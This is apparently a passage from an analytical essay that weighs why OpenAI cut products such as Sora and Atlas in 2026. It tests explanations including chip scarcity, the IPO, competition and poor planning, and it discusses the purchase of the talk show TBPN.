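OpenAI's decision to leave video out of ChatGPT is better evidence of a chip shortage. A company with plenty of chips would probably have kept video as an extra for subscribers. If such a company would drop the feature three times in ten, and a company short of chips would drop it nine times in ten, the decision triples the odds that OpenAI was short of chips.

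凤凰网's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), which summarises a TIME cover story, lists selling computing power to others among OpenAI's ambitions, along with humanoid robots and devices that connect to the brain. The plan to sell computing power is consistent with a shortage, because OpenAI could be short of chips in 2026 and still expect a surplus once its new data centres open. The list is a better reason to doubt that the company has learned to limit itself than to doubt the shortage.

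### Was it getting ready to sell shares?

Many reporters linked the cuts to the IPO. Axios wrote that unprofitable, energy-intensive products were "bound to be the first heads to roll" before a listing, and that closing Sora also removed a whole category of copyright and safety risks. Xin and colleagues added that after OpenAI announced a huge funding round in February, investors began to ask how it would turn growth into profit.

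A company preparing to go public should cut whatever loses money, embarrasses it or will not earn anything soon. Sora and adult mode fit that description, but so does the device, which OpenAI kept.

The coming IPO could also have led OpenAI to launch products rather than close them. Grzybowski argues in *OpenAI: The Side Quest Problem* that a company heading for a listing must avoid looking as if it is falling behind, so it launches a product in every field where its rivals have one. That would explain the many launches in autumn 2025. But if a coming IPO can explain both launches and closures, a closure alone is weak evidence that the IPO was the reason.

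The timing is a better test. In March, investors widely expected OpenAI to list in the fourth quarter of 2026. By September, Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) reported safety as a reason for the delay. If the listing had been the main reason for the cuts, the extra time should have allowed OpenAI to bring something back. It did not bring back Sora, and it shut down Atlas on schedule in August.

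This test is not decisive either, because a company that postpones its listing after missing revenue targets has even more reason to cut costs. The link to the IPO is clearest in December 2026, when Brockman presented the new revenue measure as preparation for operating as a public company. OpenAI made no comparable statement linking the IPO to the decisions in March.

### Was it reacting to competitors?

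Malik pointed to competition, writing that OpenAI was concentrating on business because "enterprise is exactly where Anthropic is eating their lunch". Altman came close to agreeing in August when he told TIME, "We clearly had some missteps as a company." He said OpenAI had fallen behind in its choice of products and in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*.

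If competitors drove the changes, each change should have followed a rival's success and moved resources towards that rival's market. The two rounds of narrowing fit this prediction well. OpenAI focused on ChatGPT after Google released Gemini 3, and on coding after Claude Code became popular.

Xin and colleagues cite estimates from the data company Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while the share held by Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. The market was growing quickly, so ChatGPT was not necessarily losing users, but its falling share helps explain why Altman was worried in December.

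Competing with Google was a reason to keep Sora, Atlas and Instant Checkout, since Google has a video model, a browser and a shopping service. But Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI with business customers without running a social video app. Once OpenAI began to treat Anthropic as the more urgent threat, it had much less reason to keep those products.

Competition explains less about how particular products ended. Anthropic's success gave OpenAI a reason to put more chips into Codex, but it had nothing to do with shops that would not join Instant Checkout.

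### Was it exploring before it focused?

OpenAI's own explanation, given by Simo, is that companies go through phases of exploration and phases of refocus. If OpenAI was experimenting in 2025, it should have dropped products that did badly, expanded those that did well and applied what it learned.

Sora had a fair test and failed it, while Codex passed its test. Besides the falling downloads, Xin and colleagues cite data from the research company Sensor Tower showing that users spent about 13 minutes a day in Sora, compared with roughly 90 minutes in TikTok.

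OpenAI's change of approach to shopping may be the best evidence that it learned something. Few shops had been willing to connect to Instant Checkout, and ChatGPT Wallet did not require them to connect.

Other cases fit poorly with the idea that OpenAI was running experiments. It never tested adult mode on the public, and most computer users could not install Atlas. In December 2025, it agreed to a three-year licence with Disney for Sora, whose downloads were already falling. OpenAI would have had little reason to do that if it had regarded Sora as a six-month experiment.

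*Pivoting in Business and Entrepreneurship* describes companies that run experiments and decide beforehand what result would make them change course. OpenAI has never said how many users Sora needed, or by when, though it may have had an internal target. Without a target set in advance, a company can call any failed product an experiment afterwards.

The review also found that leaders use talk of a pivot to make a change look legitimate, often by linking the new plan to the company's founding aims. Brockman did this in the Stratechery interview when he called the corporate structure changeable and the mission "invariant". Simo's account serves the same purpose. It may still be true, but she gave it after OpenAI had chosen what to cut, so it is weaker evidence than a plan written in 2025 would have been.

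### Or did it plan badly?

The analyst Benedict Evans made the best-known case for this before the cuts began. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he wrote that OpenAI's strategy for much of 2025 felt like "everything, all at once, yesterday". He listed two app platforms, a browser, a video app, Ive's device, medical research and advertising, and said he had forgotten some others.

Evans blamed the way AI laboratories work, in which researchers discover that a model can do something new and managers then have to find a product for it. He quoted Simo, who described researchers bringing her an impressive result after months of work and asking how she was going to use it in ChatGPT. Sora started this way, as research, and Altman acknowledged in 2025 that its target audience was still unclear, according to Xin and colleagues.

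The TIME article suggests that the same habit held back OpenAI in coding. Its models scored well on tests, but the company paid too little attention to what programmers needed in practice, such as the ability to resume an interrupted task or work with many files.

If poor planning was the problem, we would expect OpenAI to have reversed decisions soon after making them and to have often surprised its partners. The end of Sora fits, since OpenAI had just added a video editor and gave Disney almost no warning. Adult mode also fits, because Altman announced it before OpenAI had a reliable way to keep children out.

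There are two good replies to this criticism. The first comes from Evans himself, who thought Altman might be using OpenAI's high valuation to buy lasting advantages while investors would still accept its shares. OpenAI did pay for io in shares, and it offered Disney warrants. If shares are an unusually cheap way to pay, making many bets at once is reasonable even if most of them fail.

The second reply is that a company that launched only products with a convincing business plan might not have released ChatGPT. Brockman told Thompson that OpenAI had to pay its roughly 200 early testers to use the chatbot. The company released it in 2022 mainly to get its computer systems ready for GPT-4, and did not expect that version to become popular. ChatGPT's success may also have led OpenAI's managers to trust unplanned launches too much.

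### The purchase of TBPN

OpenAI bought the Technology Business Programming Network, or TBPN, on April 2, 2026. John Coogan and Jordi Hays had started it in late 2024, hoping to compete with broadcasters such as CNBC. The show streams live for three hours every weekday and features interviews with many of the technology industry's chief executives. According to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), it has a small but influential audience in Silicon Valley, and some people took the news of the purchase for a late April Fools' joke.

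Simo explained the purchase in a message to staff, which OpenAI published as *OpenAI acquires TBPN* (OpenAI, 2026). She wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us" and that OpenAI had a responsibility to create room for a constructive conversation about AI. She also wanted the team's help with marketing outside the show.

Simo promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. Altman posted that he did not expect the hosts "to go any easier on us", as Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported. But the team reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whose job is to defend the company's interests in public. That makes it harder to believe the hosts will be as tough on OpenAI as before, even if nobody ever gives them an order.

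OpenAI did not disclose the purchase price, but PPC Land (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put it in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". If the price was $200 million, it was about as much as OpenAI spent in one day that quarter, or as much as Sora would lose in 200 days at its reported loss of $1 million a day.

That comparison helps to separate two of the explanations. If OpenAI had closed Sora mainly to save money before its IPO, it would hardly have spent so much on a talk show nine days later. A shortage of chips, by contrast, was no obstacle to buying one. (OpenAI may have paid partly in shares, which would weaken the argument.)

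OpenAI's purchase of the talk show TBPN fits poorly with its promise to focus. Reuters' *OpenAI acquires technology talk show TBPN in surprise move* (2026) called it surprising because OpenAI had just shelved Sora to concentrate on coding tools. It also differed from the company's earlier acquisitions, which were mostly meant to recruit AI specialists, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026).

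Fortune's editor-in-chief argued that the TBPN deal was not completely crazy (Shontell, 2026, *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*). OpenAI was about to ask investors and business customers for a lot of trust, and many of them watch TBPN. If the show improves OpenAI's reputation, it could help with a stock market listing. But OpenAI could have bought a lot of publicity for $200 million without having to persuade viewers that a programme it owned was independent.

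### Testing the explanations case by case

"For" means the explanation gave a good reason to expect the event, and "against" means it gave a reason to expect something else. A dash means it did neither.

| Event | Scarce compute | IPO | Competition | Exploring, then focus | Poor planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney deal for a shrinking app | – | – | – | Against | For |
| End of Sora | For | For | Mixed | For | – |
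| End of Instant Checkout | – | – | – | For | – |
| Atlas moved into the superapp | – | – | For | Mixed | – |
| Adult mode shelved | – | For | – | Against | For |
| Device kept | For | Against | For | – | – |
| TBPN bought | – | Against | – | Against | For |
| Chips and staff moved to Codex | For | For | For | For | Against |

Competition counts as "for" Atlas because Anthropic already had a combined desktop app, and as "for" the device because Apple's agreement with Google made it riskier to depend on the iPhone. The last row counts against poor planning because a leader who could not choose between projects would have had trouble concentrating on one.

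Adding up the columns would be misleading, because the events are not equally important. Moving OpenAI's chips and staff to Codex affected the company far more than a talk show did. "Poor planning" is also easy to apply to anything in hindsight. If OpenAI had cancelled the device, critics could have called that poor planning too, so keeping it is no evidence either way.

No event counts against scarce compute or competition, although they leave several events unexplained. Only exploration explains the end of Instant Checkout, and poor planning explains the three events that count against exploration. The IPO is the weakest explanation, because OpenAI kept one expensive project and bought another company when investors might have preferred it to do neither.

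### Does OpenAI drop products unusually fast?

Large technology companies regularly abandon products. The table shows the time from each product's launch, or first public invitations, to the announcement that the company was abandoning it.

| Product | Launch | Announced end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sora app | September 2025 | March 2026 | 6 months |
| OpenAI's Atlas browser | October 2025 | July 2026 | Under 9 months |
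| Google Wave, for messages and shared documents | September 2009 | August 2010 | 10 months |
| Amazon's Fire Phone | July 2014 | September 2015 | About 13 months |
| Facebook's Lasso, for short videos | November 2018 | July 2020 | 20 months |
| Google Stadia, for streaming games | November 2019 | September 2022 | 34 months |

OpenAI was faster than the others, though only slightly faster than Google was with Wave. Lasso is the closest match to Sora, since it was also a short-video app that tried to compete with TikTok, and Facebook kept it more than three times as long. However, these are a few famous failures, not a representative sample. A proper comparison would need to include every product each company launched.

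OpenAI has a plain financial reason to be quicker. Google could pay for Stadia from its advertising profits for almost three years. Evans points out that OpenAI has no profitable older business to support it while it competes in one of the most expensive industries in history. An unpopular video app also costs far more to run than an unpopular messaging tool.

Google did not always drop products quickly in its early years. Kirtley mentions that it once planned to earn money by licensing its search engine, selling search hardware to offices and showing ads, though the founders were not very excited about the ads. Google kept selling the office hardware for many years after ads became its main business. It could let an unimportant product continue, while OpenAI needed the chips.

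News coverage makes OpenAI look more erratic than it is, because failed launches get more articles than products that keep working. The list of "dead" projects that Engadget reproduced from social media in July included the IPO, which had only been delayed.

The record looks different when it includes the products that survived. Between August 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI launched the Go subscription, Sora, Instant Checkout, Atlas, Prism, advertising and Frontier. By December 2026 it had ended Sora and Instant Checkout and moved the functions of Atlas and Prism into other products. The other three were still running. Ending two products out of seven is not a remarkable failure rate for new technology, but moving two more into other products within a year is more unusual. Prism launched in January and was no longer a separate product by mid-April, according to FOMO Daily's *These departures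 are a signal, not just a staffing update*.

### Strength or instability?

Some observers admired the cuts. *The Sora Shutdown*, an article by the venture capital firm Founder Collective, described the end of Sora as a reminder that even a company with OpenAI's money and talent cannot do everything at once. Its author had enjoyed making Sora videos but saw the value of having someone in a board meeting who says no. Xin and colleagues called the closure "strategic subtraction" and did not think OpenAI was desperate.

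OpenAI could have said no earlier. Closing Sora in March was better than paying for it until December, but never launching a social network would have saved more. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, because nobody knew in September 2025 how people would react to the app. It is stronger for the cancelled Disney deal, because the app's decline was already visible when OpenAI agreed to it.

Engadget called the end of Atlas "more a change in strategy" than a failure, and agreed with Rebecca Bellan of TechCrunch that OpenAI had come to see the browser as a feature. But users who have to switch browsers after ten months may hesitate to adopt the next product. Business customers are likely to be even more careful, because they build their work around what they buy.

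Others saw a lack of direction. When Altman declared the code red in December 2025, Thompson wrote that OpenAI's "lack of focus" had long worried him (quoted in Reece, 2025). For years he had wanted the company to give up its enterprise business and concentrate on ChatGPT, but he had eventually conceded the point. Eight months after the code red, businesses were providing more than half of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI needed focus, but if it had focused too early, it might have dropped the business it came to rely on.

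In *Wait, Chat Is Dead?*, the media entrepreneur John Battelle (2026) pointed out a contradiction between two of OpenAI's plans. He wrote that the company had projected more than $100 billion in advertising revenue only two months before one of its senior employees declared that chat was dead. His concern was reasonable, because OpenAI shows its ads beside chats. The best answer to it is that OpenAI kept the chatbot and its advertising revenue grew rapidly. But OpenAI has not explained how ads would work if people handed most of their shopping to an agent that looks at web pages for them.

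*OpenAI missed multiple revenue targets* (2026), from the investment research firm Morningstar, focused more on money. It argued that OpenAI's spending commitments were fixed while its revenue was not, and that OpenAI managed the difference badly. It also noted that Altman and Friar had jointly called a report of friction between them "ridiculous", and argued that a denial like that usually means the report is close to the truth. The denial is poor evidence of friction, because two executives who got on well would also deny such a report.

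Morningstar's own figures partly support the other side, with annualised revenue per employee at about $5.6 million for OpenAI and $6 million for Anthropic. If OpenAI's many projects had occupied large numbers of employees with work that earned nothing, the gap should have been wider than 7%. But revenue per employee doesn't account for the use of chips, which OpenAI was short of.

Research on startups does not settle whether changing course often is good or bad. Bandera and Thomas report in *Pivoting Strategies* that some studies find pivots improve a company's performance, while others find that too many harm it. Among the entrepreneurs Allen, Combs and colleagues studied, those who saw a better opportunity changed their companies slowly and only in part, while those whose companies were in danger of failing changed them quickly and thoroughly.

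OpenAI's case mixes the two. It announced most of its cuts within a few weeks, as a company in danger would. But it had just secured the largest private funding round on record, and it kept most of its old business. Codex was a better opportunity, and Anthropic's growth made OpenAI hurry to take it.

### Which explanations work together?

The explanations answer different questions, so several can be true at once. OpenAI had too many projects because it launched products before it knew who would use them, an approach that ChatGPT's success had made seem sensible. It did not have enough chips for all of them, so it had to choose. It chose coding because Anthropic had shown how much companies would pay for it and because Codex was already growing. The consumer products with weak results then lost their place.

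The chip shortage and competition each made the other harder to handle. OpenAI could have responded to Anthropic and kept video in ChatGPT if it had had enough chips. Without a strong competitor, it could have moved more slowly and perhaps released Atlas for Windows before judging it.

OpenAI's explanation that it explored first and then focused is partly right. The company tested products and learned from some of them, but in 2025 it probably had no plan for when to stop exploring. Brockman saw "some truth" in the view that OpenAI had been late to agents. Simo described a "wake-up call" from a competitor, which a planned change would not have needed.

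The evidence is strongest against the IPO as the main cause of the March decisions. The IPO may have made executives look harder at Sora's costs and worry more about adult mode. Its influence seems to have grown later in the year, as sales slowed and the listing came closer.

OpenAI's next decisions could show which of the two strongest explanations is better. If it returns to video or other entertainment when its new data centres open, the shortage of chips was probably the real limit, but if it gives the extra chips to Codex as well, competition for business customers mattered more. The reported talks about licensing Sora to its former leader's startup point towards the shortage, because OpenAI would keep a stake in video while another company paid for the computing.
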